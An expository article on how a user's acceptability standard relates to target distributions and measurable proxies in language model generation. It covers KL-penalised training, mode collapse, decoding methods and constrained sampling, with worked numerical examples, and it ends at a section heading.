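# Acceptability functions, target distributions and their proxies in language model generation

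## The user's goal as an acceptability function

People use language models, which are programs that assign probabilities to texts, to produce proofs, summaries, translations and programs. Each user has some standard that the output should meet, and researchers express it in two closely related forms. An acceptability function gives each possible output a score, and a target distribution specifies how often each output should appear. Nobody can observe either one directly, because most users could not state their standard in full and have never seen most of the outputs it would have to cover. Developers therefore optimise measurable proxies, such as the model's own probabilities, a second model that predicts human ratings, or a suite of software tests. A system that scores well on its proxy may not meet the user's standard, and the gap depends on how the proxy was built and how hard the system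 optimises it.

### Models and generators

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x and the tokens written so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The probability of a whole text y is the product of these:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | y₁, x) · p(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) · …

A language model assigns a probability to every text it could write. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats a model as a probability distribution over whole sequences and ignores how it builds them token by token. This is enough for most purposes.

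A small example makes the later definitions easier to check. Suppose a prompt has only four possible outputs, a, b, c and d, and the model gives them probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The user would accept b or c and reject a or d. The user would then reject the most probable output, a, and a single draw from the model would be acceptable half the time.

A generator is any procedure that uses a language model to produce outputs. The simplest one, ancestral sampling, draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. A generator can also be a whole program. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch et al., 2024), a survey of such procedures, sketches one that prompts a model for five proofs by contradiction and five by induction, then prompts it to pick the best of the ten. Each of these procedures induces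 a probability distribution over outputs. Greedy decoding puts all the probability on one text. Nobody could write out the distribution for the proof-writing program, so one can only run the program and collect samples.

### Scores, targets and distances

Welleck and colleagues assume that the user has some underlying measure of acceptability, A, which assigns a real number to any set S of outputs. Dividing each score by the sum of all the scores turns them into probabilities, and these make up the target distribution q:

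q(S) = A(S) / Σ A(S′), where the sum runs over every candidate set S′.

The ideal generator g is the one whose distribution is closest to this target. It minimises d(q, g), where d is some measure of the distance between two distributions.

In the four-output case, suppose each set holds one output. A gives 1 to b and c and 0 to a and d, so normalising the scores gives b and c a probability of one half each. This target does not depend on the model's own probabilities, which favour b over c by three to two. Other formulations include the model's probabilities in the target, either by removing the unacceptable outputs and rescaling the rest, as in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024), or by weighting each output according to its reward.

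Normalising A requires more than a ranking. The scores must be non-negative and have a finite total, but the definition allows any real number and doesn't state these conditions. The relative sizes of the scores also matter. If the user scored a and d at 1 and b and c at 2, the ranking would be the same as before, but the target would return a or d a third of the time. Few people who ask for a summary could say whether one draft is twice as acceptable as another, so the target distribution contains information that the user may never have had.

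The choice of d is just as open, and it can change which generator counts as closer to the target. The usual candidate is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. KL(q ‖ g) is the average, over outputs drawn from q, of the logarithm of q(y)/g(y). It is zero when the two distributions agree, and its value can change when they are swapped. KL(g ‖ q) is 0.71 for the plain model and infinite for a rival generator that always returns b, because the rival never produces c. KL(q ‖ g) is 0.69 for the rival and infinite for the plain model, because the plain model sometimes produces a and d, to which the target gives no probability. A user with one question to ask would prefer the rival, because its answer is always acceptable, but a user who wants to see the range of acceptable answers might well prefer the plain model, even though some of its outputs are unacceptable.

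Welleck and colleagues use the first direction in their definition of a sampler. Korbak and colleagues show that the standard method of training a model against a reward amounts to minimising the second, with its own target distribution.

### Why acceptability applies to sets

Korbak and colleagues argue that the goal should be a distribution rather than a single best output, because even if a reward captured human preferences perfectly, nobody would want a model that only ever wrote the highest-scoring text. They concede in a footnote that translation and summarisation look like exceptions, since a reader arguably needs only the best output. They reply that a full distribution lets one measure the model's uncertainty, and that the single most probable output is often poor anyway. This shows that a distribution is useful, but not quite that the reader wants one.

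If A scores sets of outputs, we don't have to decide in advance whether outputs should vary, because that depends on the user's own standard. When a problem has only one correct proof, A can give a high score to the set containing just that proof, and the target distribution then puts its probability on that set. If a user wants several summaries to read side by side, A can give high scores to sets whose summaries are both good and varied.

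A score for single texts cannot express the goal of getting two different acceptable texts from the four outputs. Of the six possible pairs, only b with c has a positive score, so the target for pairs puts all its probability on that pair. The single-output target gives b and c a probability of one half each, so two independent draws from it produce both texts only half the time, and no other single-output distribution does better. Two independent draws from the plain model produce both 12 per cent of the time. To serve this user, a generator has to choose the second text based on the first.

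Uncertainty about what the user means gives another reason to score sets. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a parallel formalisation in which the user's intent is hidden and each possible intent has a prior probability given the prompt. A completion is either acceptable or not for each intent, and averaging over the intents gives its probability of being acceptable, which serves as the score. The user then accepts the completion or asks for another, and a completion's value never falls as its probability of being acceptable rises.

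Suppose 70 per cent of people who type a certain request for a biographical note want a formal one, the rest want a playful one, and neither group would accept the other kind. A formal note then scores 0.7 and a playful note 0.3. Treating these scores as frequencies, as the target distribution does, is doubtful if the system answers only once, because matching the target satisfies 58 per cent of users, while always writing a formal note satisfies 70 per cent. But if users can ask again, a system that writes only formal notes never satisfies the minority, while a set with one note of each kind satisfies everyone and so scores 1. Whether the proportional target is sensible therefore depends on how many tries the user gets, which a score for single texts does not capture.

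### The chain of stand-ins

Welleck and colleagues acknowledge that in practice nobody knows how to measure a user's acceptability, or the notion of distance that the user would want. They treat generation methods as ways of optimising some proxy for acceptability. In their notation, the reward function r, a specified score for outputs, is a proxy for the user's standard A, and the scoring model v, a learned approximation, is a proxy for r. The scoring model is often a reward model, which learns from human or model judgements, usually comparisons between two outputs, or a learned verifier, which estimates the probability that an output is correct. Test suites and answer checkers are also verifiers, but they are not learned and fill the place of r.

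| | A program written on request | A summary of a document |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptability function, A | does what this user needs on every input that will turn up | gives this reader what matters, without errors |
| Reward function, r | 1 if the program passes a hidden test suite, otherwise 0 | how raters would judge the summary against others |
| Scoring model, v | a model's estimate, from the code alone, that the tests will pass | a reward model fitted to a sample of the raters' comparisons |

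Each link can fail separately. If a program passes every hidden test but mishandles a case the tests left out, r differs from A, even though a scoring model v that predicted the pass was right about r. Fixing this requires better tests. If the tests are excellent but v gives high scores to tidy code that fails them, the predictor needs to be improved. When r is wrong, more training data for v only makes v reproduce r's mistakes more accurately.

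Some systems use the model's own probability as the proxy for acceptability, on the assumption that a good model assigns high probability to good answers. Welleck and colleagues report that when Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) searched for the single most probable output in machine translation, it was often the empty text. Part of the explanation is that the most probable text need not resemble the texts that a distribution typically yields. If a coin lands heads with probability 0.51, the most probable result of a hundred tosses is a hundred heads, but that result will almost never occur. Rough approximations such as greedy decoding nevertheless remain popular and often work well. Because probability is only a proxy for acceptability, an imperfect search for the most probable output can serve the user better than a perfect one.

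*Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci, 2026) examines the link between v and r in systems that sample many candidate answers, rank them with a lightweight reward model and run a more resource-intensive check on the most promising few. The check, or verifier, is exact answer matching for contest mathematics and hidden tests for programming problems. The paper describes the reward model as only a proxy for the verifier and summarizes the relation between them in one function, which gives the probability that a candidate with a given score will pass.

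Their method assumes only that the probability of passing never falls as the reward model's score rises. The scores can be badly calibrated, so a score of 0.9 need not mean a 90 per cent chance of passing. Under this assumption, Dughmi and colleagues prove that their search uses on average at most 154 times the resources of the best policy that is given the score distribution and the pass probabilities in advance. The constant is large, but it is the same for easy and hard prompts. They also prove that some assumption of this kind is necessary, because without one an adversary can force any search that lacks this information to use far more resources than the informed policy. Their checks on the mathematics and programming benchmarks supported their assumption both overall and for individual prompts.

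This analysis concerns only v and r. It defines correctness as whatever the verifier accepts, so a program that passes the hidden tests counts as correct even if it doesn't meet the user's needs. That is a reasonable way to study how much search is needed, but even a perfect result would leave the link between r and A unexamined.

The notation in the literature makes the links easy to confuse. Dughmi and colleagues write r for the reward model's score, which is v in the chain above. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, use r for a learned reward model, a learned verifier and a set of unit tests. Under the heading "Verifiers Define the Target", they build the target distribution directly from that score and the model's probabilities. They give the user's standard no symbol of its own, though they warn that verifiers are learned or incomplete and that a system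 can exploit an inaccurate one. Welleck and colleagues mostly use r for an output's score, but in their general statement of the generation problem, r takes two distributions, the target and the generator's, and measures how well the second serves the first. From here on, r means a score for outputs.

A system can produce bad outputs even with perfect proxies, because the generator may not reach the target distribution. Korbak and colleagues treat choosing a target distribution and approximating it as separate problems, and the choice does not depend on the method of approximation. A bad output may therefore come from a target that misrepresents the user's preferences or from a poor approximation of an accurate target, and someone who sees only the output cannot tell which.

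### Steering a model toward a score

Three more terms describe how systems use a score. The reference model is the language model before it is trained or steered toward a reward. In the running example, it is the distribution 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1. It supplies the candidate texts and also serves as an anchor, since a pretrained model's text is already fluent and varied, and most users would like to keep it that way.

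Regularisation strength, written β, sets the price of moving away from that anchor. Training of the usual kind looks for a distribution π that maximises

(average reward under π) − β · KL(π ‖ reference model).

The larger β is, the closer the model stays to where it started and the less hard it is optimised for the reward. Dai and Du write λ for the same quantity and call it a temperature. They note that it limits how far the target can move from the reference model, and so how much damage an inaccurate score can do. Welleck and colleagues reverse the convention in one formula for steering with a classifier, where a larger β gives the classifier more weight.

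Best-of-N draws N outputs and returns the one with the highest score. It doesn't change the model's parameters and needs only samples and a score, so it works even on a model available only through a text interface. If the score is perfect, best-of-4 in the running example fails only when none of the four draws is b or c, which happens about 6 per cent of the time. The model's coverage at four samples, the chance that at least one of them is good, is therefore about 94 per cent. If the score is imperfect, a larger N also produces more outputs whose scores are too high. This can lead to overoptimisation, where a higher proxy score goes with a lower true reward.

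### Kinds of evidence

Different kinds of evidence bear on different ones of these links. Derivations start from a stated goal and work out exactly what distribution a perfect generator would have, but they cannot show whether the goal was the right one. Where a scoring model learns from human judgement, agreement studies count how often it gives a higher score to the output that people preferred. This tests v against r on the sampled outputs. Disagreement among the people also gives some idea of how far r can be from any one user's standard.

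A proof starts from an imperfect score and assumptions about its errors, and derives what must happen when a system optimises that score. The conclusions are only as relevant as the assumptions are realistic, but a proof can show which assumption the result depends on. In simulations, a large reward model, called the gold reward model, provides the true reward, which is the score that an experiment treats as the real goal. Experimenters can then track the proxy and the true reward together, which is almost never possible with human users. The drawback is that the true reward is itself a learned model, and these simulations do not involve the acceptability function A.

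Mathematics and programming allow a more direct check of the link between r and A, at least for tasks where correctness is most of what the user wants. An auditor can compare a verifier's results with independently established answers, or write the tests that a suite left out. Observations of systems in training and in use cover the systems that people actually rely on, but they rarely include a measurement of the true reward. They are therefore more useful for showing that a system can depart from the user's standard than for showing how often it does.

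## Derivations: the distribution each reading of the goal implies

A target distribution proportional to A exists only if no score is negative and the scores have a positive, finite sum. For most requests the sum is infinite, because texts have no maximum length and infinitely many of them are usually acceptable. For example, if a program does what the user needs, so does the same program with any number of blank lines at the end. If each version scores 1, the sum is infinite, and the target does not exist because no probability distribution can give infinitely many texts the same positive probability.

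A length limit makes the sum finite, but a generator that matched the resulting target perfectly would be useless. Suppose an acceptable program may end with a comment of up to 500 characters, drawn from an alphabet of 100. There are a hundred times as many comments of 500 characters as of 499, so about 99 per cent of acceptable programs have a comment of the maximum length, and nearly all of those comments are gibberish.

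Weighting each score by the reference model's probability, π₀(y), repairs this:

q(y) = π₀(y) · A(y) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(y′) · A(y′).

Z is now the average acceptability of the reference model's outputs. It is finite whenever the scores have an upper bound, and positive whenever the model has some chance of producing an acceptable text. In the running example, where the user accepts b and c, Z is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, and the target assigns probability 0.6 to b and 0.4 to c, instead of 0.5 to each.

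The user was indifferent between b and c, so the preference for b comes entirely from the model's probabilities. That is tolerable when those probabilities reflect something the user cares about, such as fluency or the absence of gibberish comments, but less so when an acceptable answer is improbable only because the training data contained few like it.

### Maximising, matching and filtering

A user who scores outputs might want the highest-scoring output, outputs sampled in proportion to their scores, or any output that meets a threshold. These goals imply different distributions. For example, suppose the user's graded scores are 0.2 for a, 0.9 for b, 0.8 for c and 0.1 for d.

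| Reading of the goal | a | b | c | d | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| Maximise the score | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Match the scores in proportion | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| Keep only outputs that score at least 0.5 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.86 |

Maximisation puts all the probability on b because an average can't exceed its largest term, and any probability on another output pulls the average below 0.9. If b and c tied for first place, every split between them would be equally good. Korbak and colleagues call this concentration "distribution collapse". They distinguish it from reward misspecification and poor exploration, since it would occur even with a perfect reward and a training procedure that tried every text. They report that researchers have seen its symptoms, less fluent and more repetitive text,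 in tasks including translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation.

Matching avoids collapse, but even a perfect generator would return a or d 15 per cent of the time, because the user gave those outputs positive scores and the target reproduces them. The problem gets worse as the number of poor outputs grows. If there are also ten thousand gibberish outputs that score 0.01 each, a perfect match returns gibberish 98 per cent of the time. Weighting by the reference model reduces the problem, because a good model gives gibberish little probability, but doesn't remove it.

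The general definition of generation covers both readings, depending on how closeness to the target is measured. Welleck and colleagues express maximisation by scoring a generator on the average target probability of its outputs. By that measure, a generator that matches the proportional target in the table scores 0.375, while one that always returns b scores 0.45. Being "close to the target" therefore means matching it only if closeness is measured by a divergence that is smallest when the two distributions are equal.

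A user who wants one translation and trusts the score should maximise. Matching makes sense when the scores are frequencies, as in simulating the answers of a varied population or drawing hypotheses in proportion to their plausibility. Filtering suits requirements that an output either meets or doesn't, such as that a proof checks, a program compiles, or a reply contains no curse words. Filtering also requires the least from the user, who has to choose only one cutoff and need not specify how much better b is than c.

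### Likelihood as a proxy

The oldest proxy for acceptability is the model's own probability. Maximum a posteriori (MAP) decoding searches for the most probable text. Greedy decoding can miss it, because choosing the most probable token at each step does not always produce the most probable text. Stahlberg and Byrne found that exact search sometimes returns an empty translation, so even the most probable text can be unacceptable.

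A model can give an empty translation a higher probability than a good one because a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If a model gives each token of a good twenty-token translation a probability of 0.7, the whole translation has a probability of 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008. The empty translation needs only one token, the end-of-text marker. If the model gives that marker a probability of 0.001 at the start, the empty translation is more probable than the good one.

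The model may still be an adequate translator. Suppose it gives the empty text a probability of 0.25 and each of five near-identical correct translations a probability of 0.15. Sampling then produces a correct translation three times out of four. MAP decoding always produces the empty text, because it picks the single most probable text and the probability of a correct translation is split among five wordings.

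Minimum Bayes risk decoding is the reply from decision theory. It treats the model's distribution as a set of beliefs about what a good output would look like and picks the text with the highest expected usefulness under those beliefs:

choose the y that maximises Σ p(y′ | x) · u(y, y′),

where u(y, y′) says how useful y would be if y′ were the right answer. In translation u is usually a measure of similarity. Let it be 1 between a text and itself, 0.8 between two of the paraphrases, and 0 between a paraphrase and the empty text. The empty text then scores 0.25, and each paraphrase scores 0.15 + 4 × 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.63. The similar wordings support each other, and the empty text loses. If u were 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, the formula would reduce to MAP decoding. MAP decoding therefore amounts to assuming that a translation which differs from the right one by a comma is worthless.

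Summing over all texts is infeasible, so the system samples texts from the model and uses them both as candidates and to estimate the beliefs. Korbak and colleagues credit Eikema and Aziz (2020) with applying the method to neural translation, and they mention self-consistency as a related method. Self-consistency samples many worked solutions to a problem and returns the most common final answer, which is minimum Bayes risk decoding with u equal to 1 when two final answers agree and 0 otherwise.

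This handles the scattering of probability well, but the likelihood is still a proxy for what the user wants. If the model has learned something false, the candidates share the error and the method returns it with high confidence. The similarity measure is a second proxy.

### Reward with a KL penalty

The KL-penalised training objective has an optimum with a simple closed form, and it takes four steps to find it. With π for the trained model's distribution, the objective is

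J(π) = Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · log[π(y) / π₀(y)].

First, put both terms under one sum. Since r(y) equals β · log exp(r(y)/β),

J(π) = −β · Σ π(y) · log[π(y) / (π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β))].

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the quantities π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) don't add up to 1. So, next, let Z be their sum and define

π\*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Substituting Z · π\*(y) into the objective gives

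J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*).

Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when its two distributions are equal. The objective therefore has a unique maximum at π = π\*.

Two KL divergences are easy to confuse here. The penalty in the objective is the divergence from the trained model to the reference model. Training minimises the divergence from the trained model to π\*, which combines the reference model with the reward.

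In the running example, with a reward of 1 for b and c and 0 for a and d, setting β to 1 gives b a probability of 0.44, c 0.29, a 0.22 and d 0.05. Texts sampled from this target are still unacceptable 27 per cent of the time. At β = 0.2 that falls to 0.7 per cent. The objective's value at β = 1 is 0.62 for the optimum, 0.50 for the untrained model and −0.20 for a model that always returns b. That last value is negative because the model's penalty for departing from the reference model is larger than the full reward it receives.

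The exponential also allows negative scores to be normalised, since exp(r/β) is always positive. Adding a constant to every reward leaves the distribution unchanged, because the resulting factor cancels when dividing by Z. This suits rewards learned from comparisons, which determine only the differences in reward between outputs. If the target is instead directly proportional to A, adding a constant to every score changes the distribution, but doubling every score does not. With the exponential, doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A developer who moves a score from one formula to the other therefore changes the goal.

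Korbak and colleagues interpret π\* as a Bayesian posterior, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as evidence about which texts are good. To make this exact, they assume that rewards are never positive, so that exp(r(y)) lies between 0 and 1 and can serve as the probability that y is satisfactory. If r is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, then π\* at β = 1 is the distribution of the reference model's texts given that they are inoffensive. Training by gradient steps then approximates this posterior, a standard technique called variational inference.

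They prefer this reading mainly because the method's success depends on the KL term. Maximising reward without it leads to a degenerate distribution, while methods that minimise a divergence to a target without using reinforcement learning, such as Generative Distributional Control, perform about as well as the usual method. The Bayesian account also explains the form of the penalty, which seems ad hoc when described in terms of rewards.

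The weak point of this account is β. At β = 0.1, the evidence term becomes the probability of inoffensiveness raised to the tenth power, as if ten independent judges had each passed the text. A text with a 0.9 chance of being inoffensive then gets a weight of 0.35, and a text with a 0.5 chance gets 0.001. In practice, developers don't have ten independent judges and choose β because the results look good. The mathematics is correct for any β, but only some values correspond to a belief that anyone holds, and Korbak and colleagues concede that their account offers little guidance on choosing one. The account also doesn't explain why average reward rises roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence during training, as Bai and colleagues (2022) observed.

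When acceptability is a yes or no, Korbak and colleagues suggest using it directly as a filter. For a dialogue system that must never curse, the target is π₀(y) · b(y) / Z, where b(y) is 1 if y contains no curse word and 0 if it does. Their text swaps these two values, but its next sentence makes the intention clear. Texts with curse words get probability zero, and the others keep their relative probabilities.

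Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, prove that with a reward of 1 for correct outputs and 0 for the rest, the KL-penalised optimum π\* approaches this filtered target as β shrinks to zero. How small β has to be depends on the problem. If the reference model is right once in a thousand tries, π\* is still wrong 87 per cent of the time at β = 0.2 and 4 per cent of the time at β = 0.1. With a single β for a whole training set, π\* is therefore wrong more often on hard prompts than on easy ones.

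The filtered target also has the smallest KL divergence to the reference model of any distribution that never returns a rejected output. That divergence is −log Z, which is 0.69 in the running example, compared with 0.71 for an even split between b and c.

### Where the diversity goes

Training against a verifier often raises pass@1, the chance that a single answer is correct, but lowers pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, call this a central paradox of such training. Researchers disagree about whether the cause is the target distribution, the divergence that training minimises to reach it, or the reward objective.

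Kruszewski and colleagues attribute the problem to the choice of divergence. KL(π ‖ π\*), often called the reverse KL, penalises a model heavily for producing what the target excludes and only mildly for omitting part of what the target includes. The forward KL, KL(π\* ‖ π), does the opposite. A network without the capacity to match the target exactly will therefore concentrate on a narrow part of it under the reverse KL and spread too widely under the forward KL. They train models on a family of divergences between the two, indexed by a parameter α that is 0 for the forward KL and 1 for the reverse KL.

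They tested this in Lean, a proof assistant that checks formal proofs mechanically. The base model was the seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT. They used about 10,000 solvable problems and held back 200 of them for testing. A proof scored 1 if Lean accepted it and 0 otherwise. For comparison, they ran several standard methods, including a version of GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which draws several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that beat the group's average. They then drew 256 proofs per test problem.

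| Training | pass@1 (%) | pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 55.3 | 86.5 |
| GRPO, β = 0 | 70.0 | 81.0 |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7 | 87.0 |
| Divergence with α = 0.25 | 62.0 | 88.5 |
| Divergence with α = 0.9 | 67.0 | 86.0 |
| Divergence with α = 0.999 | 71.7 | 81.5 |

GRPO without a penalty gained almost fifteen points on single attempts but lost 5.5 points of coverage, and by sixteen samples per problem the base model had overtaken it. On one problem the researchers examined closely, the GRPO model produced sixteen identical proofs. Raising α from 0.25 towards 1 traded coverage for precision in much the same way.

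A result in their appendix explains why the reverse end behaves this way. When the target excludes some outputs, the divergence splits into a penalty for putting probability on excluded outputs and a penalty for distorting the proportions among the rest. As α approaches 1, the first penalty grows roughly as 1/(1 − α), while the second stays finite. In the running example at α = 0.999, cutting unacceptable outputs from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent lowers the divergence about twice as much as dropping c altogether raises it, so minimising the divergence is almost the same as maximising the pass rate.

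The table makes the experiment look more conclusive about the cause than it is. With 200 test problems, each half point of pass@256 is one problem, so the best coverage in the table is four problems better than the base model and three better than GRPO with β = 0.1. The GRPO run that lost coverage had no KL penalty, so by Kruszewski and colleagues' own account its reverse KL to the target was undefined. The run with β = 0.1 did minimise a reverse KL and kept its coverage, but perhaps only because it stayed close to the base model. At that β, if the base model solves a training problem 1 per cent of the time, the optimal model solves it more than 99 per cent of the time. The trained model's pass@1 on similar problems was 60.7 per cent, so it was probably far from that optimum.

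GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, place the cause in the target. Their main tool is an identity that follows from the formula for π\* when one divides the probability of one output by that of another, so that Z cancels:

log[π\*(y₁) / π\*(y₂)] = log[π₀(y₁) / π₀(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)] / β.

If two outputs have equal rewards, the last term vanishes and the ratio of their probabilities is the same as under the reference model. In the running example, b remains 1.5 times as probable as c at every β. Changing the penalty therefore cannot make an unusual correct answer more common relative to a usual correct one.

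If the rewards differ, the ratio changes exponentially. Let c earn 1 and b earn 0.9. At β = 1, b is more probable than c, and at about β = 0.25 they are equally probable. At β = 0.01, c is nearly 15,000 times as probable as b, so a user who thinks b is almost as good will almost never see it. GX-Chen and colleagues note that β = 0.001 is a common setting. At that setting, if two outputs have equal probability under the reference model, a reward gap of 0.1 makes one more than 10⁴³ times as probable as the other.

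With KL regularisation, the optimum gives a positive probability to every output that the reference model can produce, but these figures show that the probability can be as small as 10⁻⁴³. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), a paper about models that grade individual steps of reasoning, includes a short proof that KL regularisation prevents collapse. The proof relies only on the probabilities being positive, so it doesn't rule out values this small.

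GX-Chen and colleagues also deny that the direction of the KL is the main cause. The contrast between narrow and broad solutions holds when the model is too simple to represent the target, but they argue that a flexible model can come close to a target with many peaks by minimising either divergence. Putting a forward KL penalty in the objective leads to a different target, in which each output's probability is proportional to π₀(y) / (Λ − r(y)) for some constant Λ above the highest reward. Outputs with equal rewards again keep their ratio under π₀. In the 2026 conference version, they are more cautious and say that the choice of regulariser determines both the shape of the target and the divergence that training implicitly minimises.

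Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a loss. Kruszewski and colleagues want to keep the base model's variety, and the filtered target keeps it. GX-Chen and colleagues call a target diverse only if it gives every high-reward output a high probability, and by that standard the base model's skew towards b is already a fault.

The identity implies that, with rewards of 1 and 0, π\* multiplies the probability of every correct output by the same factor, which is never below 1. At β = 1 in the running example, the factor is 1.46 for both b and c. A model that reached this optimum could not have lower coverage than the base model on the same prompt. So the target can't explain the 5.5 points that GRPO lost in Lean, unless behaviour on unseen problems differs greatly from behaviour on the training set. GX-Chen and colleagues' explanation is much stronger for graded rewards and a small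 β, because the optimum itself then discards good outputs.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) analyses training with no penalty. In its idealised model, each output has its own adjustable score and training follows the exact gradient of the average reward. The log ratio of the probabilities of outputs i and j then changes at the rate pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ, where p is an output's current probability and a is its advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the current average. If two outputs have the same above-average reward, the more probable one's score rises faster, so its lead grows.

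For the four outputs, their equation gives a ratio of b to c that starts at 1.5, reaches about 2.8 when 90 per cent of outputs are acceptable, and is nearly 10 at 99 per cent. Every split between b and c gets the same reward, so this drift comes from the path that training takes, not from the objective. This account fits the unpenalised run in Lean better than either of the others.

Sinha and colleagues also state that their equation holds under KL regularisation as long as the objective remains expected return, but their proof contains no KL term. Adding one replaces the reward r(y) with r(y) − β · log[π(y)/π₀(y)]. At π\* this quantity is the same for every output, so all the advantages are zero and the ratios stop changing. Collapse is therefore not inevitable with a KL penalty, although a weak penalty may take effect too late to matter in a real training run.

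Their remedy is to divide each reward by the frequency of its outcome among the samples drawn for the same prompt. Rare correct answers then receive larger rewards, and in the idealised model the probabilities settle in proportion to the original rewards. On HypoSpace, a benchmark where each question has a finite list of valid answers, a model trained using GRPO with a KL penalty found 16 per cent of the valid answers for causal graphs, 32 per cent for three-dimensional block structures and 10 per cent for Boolean expressions. Their method raised these figures to 44, 90 and 61 per cent. The gain depends on having enough samples to estimate frequencies. With groups of four samples, the figure for causal graphs was 18 per cent.

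GX-Chen and colleagues instead raise the reward of unusual correct outputs. Their anchor is the acceptable output with the highest probability under the reference model. Every other acceptable output gets a bonus of β times the log of the ratio of the anchor's probability to its own. With b as the anchor and β = 0.1, the reward for c is 1.04 instead of 1, and the optimal distribution gives b and c equal probability. They report better diversity with no loss of quality in language models and in models that design molecules.

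Both remedies aim to spread probability evenly over good outputs, which brings back the normalisation problem. The anchored reward gives every acceptable text the same weight, so the sum diverges if there are infinitely many such texts. Under a length limit, the gibberish comments return. Training on small batches from a sensible model probably prevents this in practice, but nobody would want to reach the stated target. Sinha and colleagues avoid the problem on HypoSpace by counting outcomes, so all texts that describe the same causal graph count as one. This requires a rule for deciding when two texts describe the same outcome, which is easy to write for causal graphs but hard for essays.

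Another option, which follows from the identity, is to change the reference model, since equal rewards preserve its ratios. *SAGE*, a method from the machine-learning conference ICML, reshapes the reference distribution during training, using signals such as the model's uncertainty. It keeps the penalty because removing it can lead models to exploit flaws in the reward.

### Sampling from a filtered target

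Rejection sampling draws exactly from a filtered target by generating texts from the reference model until one passes the check. The chance that any one draw produces y and passes is π₀(y) · b(y), so among the draws that pass, y appears with exactly its target probability. The method needs 1/Z draws on average, which is two in the running example. For a theorem that the model proves once in a thousand attempts, it needs a thousand on average, and more than a third of the time the first thousand draws all fail.

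The same procedure works for graded rewards if the system accepts y with probability exp((r(y) − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward. Strong optimisation requires a small β, which can make acceptance extremely rare, so the exact procedure can need very many samples.

It would be cheaper to have a model that writes acceptable texts in the right proportions from the start. Let V(s) be the probability that the reference model, continuing from the partial text s, ends with an acceptable output. The right probability for the next token t is then

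π₀(t | s) · V(s followed by t) / V(s).

For example, suppose that a and b begin with the word "The", and c and d with "A". The reference model starts with "The" 70 per cent of the time. After "The" it produces b with probability 3/7, and after "A" it produces c with probability 2/3. Since V is 0.5 before the first word, the formula correctly gives "The" a probability of 0.7 × (3/7) / 0.5 = 0.6 and "A" a probability of 0.4.

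A common shortcut is to block only tokens that make an acceptable ending impossible. Neither first word does that here, so the system starts with "The" 70 per cent of the time and must then produce b. The output is always acceptable, but b appears with probability 0.7 instead of 0.6 because the shortcut ignores how likely each beginning was to lead to an unacceptable ending.

*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* proves that autoregressive training, in which a model learns to write token by token, cannot in general reach the filtered target on its own. One obstacle is that these models ordinarily give every token some positive probability, so some unacceptable text always remains possible. The deeper obstacle is computing V. Suppose the prompt is a logical formula with many variables, the reference model writes random true-or-false values for them, and the filter accepts only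 values that make the formula true. Checking one answer is quick, but a model with exactly the right token probabilities would also have to write a solution in a modest number of steps whenever one exists. Most computer scientists believe that no efficient method for finding such solutions exists.

The method proposed there, GUARD, combines training with rejection. It trains a proposal model to approximate the filtered target, samples from the proposal, and discards whatever fails the check. Every returned text then passes. Let Z′ be the share of the proposal's texts that pass, and write out the forward KL from the target to the proposal. It separates into two parts:

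KL(target ‖ proposal) = KL(target ‖ returned texts) − log Z′.

Both terms are non-negative, so lowering their sum limits both the distortion in what the user receives and the number of wasted draws. Suppose a proposal gives b probability 0.7, c 0.2, a 0.08 and d 0.02. It needs 1.1 draws on average instead of two, and it returns b 78 per cent of the time instead of 60. The distortion term is 0.08 and the waste term is 0.11.

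The choice of divergence also depends on whether a checker filters outputs before they reach the user. A checker can remove bad outputs with some extra draws, but it can't restore an output that the proposal never produces. The forward KL becomes infinite when the proposal omits part of the target, so it guards against the error that a checker can't correct. The reverse KL makes more sense when there is no checker at the point of use. Kruszewski and colleagues acknowledge this when they warn that weaker adherence to a verifier could be more worrying outside theorem proving.

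Twisted sequential Monte Carlo trains a second model to estimate V directly for partial texts and uses the estimates to steer many drafts at once. It extends each draft by a token, weights the draft by the new estimate divided by the old one, and then resamples, copying drafts with high weights and dropping those with low ones. Of a thousand drafts in the running example, about 700 start with "The" and 300 with "A". If the estimates are accurate, resampling changes these counts to about 600 and 400. After the final check and one more resampling, about 600 copies of b and 400 of c remain.

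The method converges on the right distribution even if the estimates are inaccurate, provided that they are never zero for a beginning that could succeed. If they were the same for both first words, nothing would change at the first step, and the final check would leave about 300 copies of b and 200 of c, which is still three to two. Errors in the estimates do waste drafts, and when there are only a few drafts, one bad estimate early on can wipe out every text that starts with "A". Because drafts are copied repeatedly, the surviving texts also often share an opening, which matters to a user who asked for several different texts.

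## Agreement studies: scores learned from human judgement

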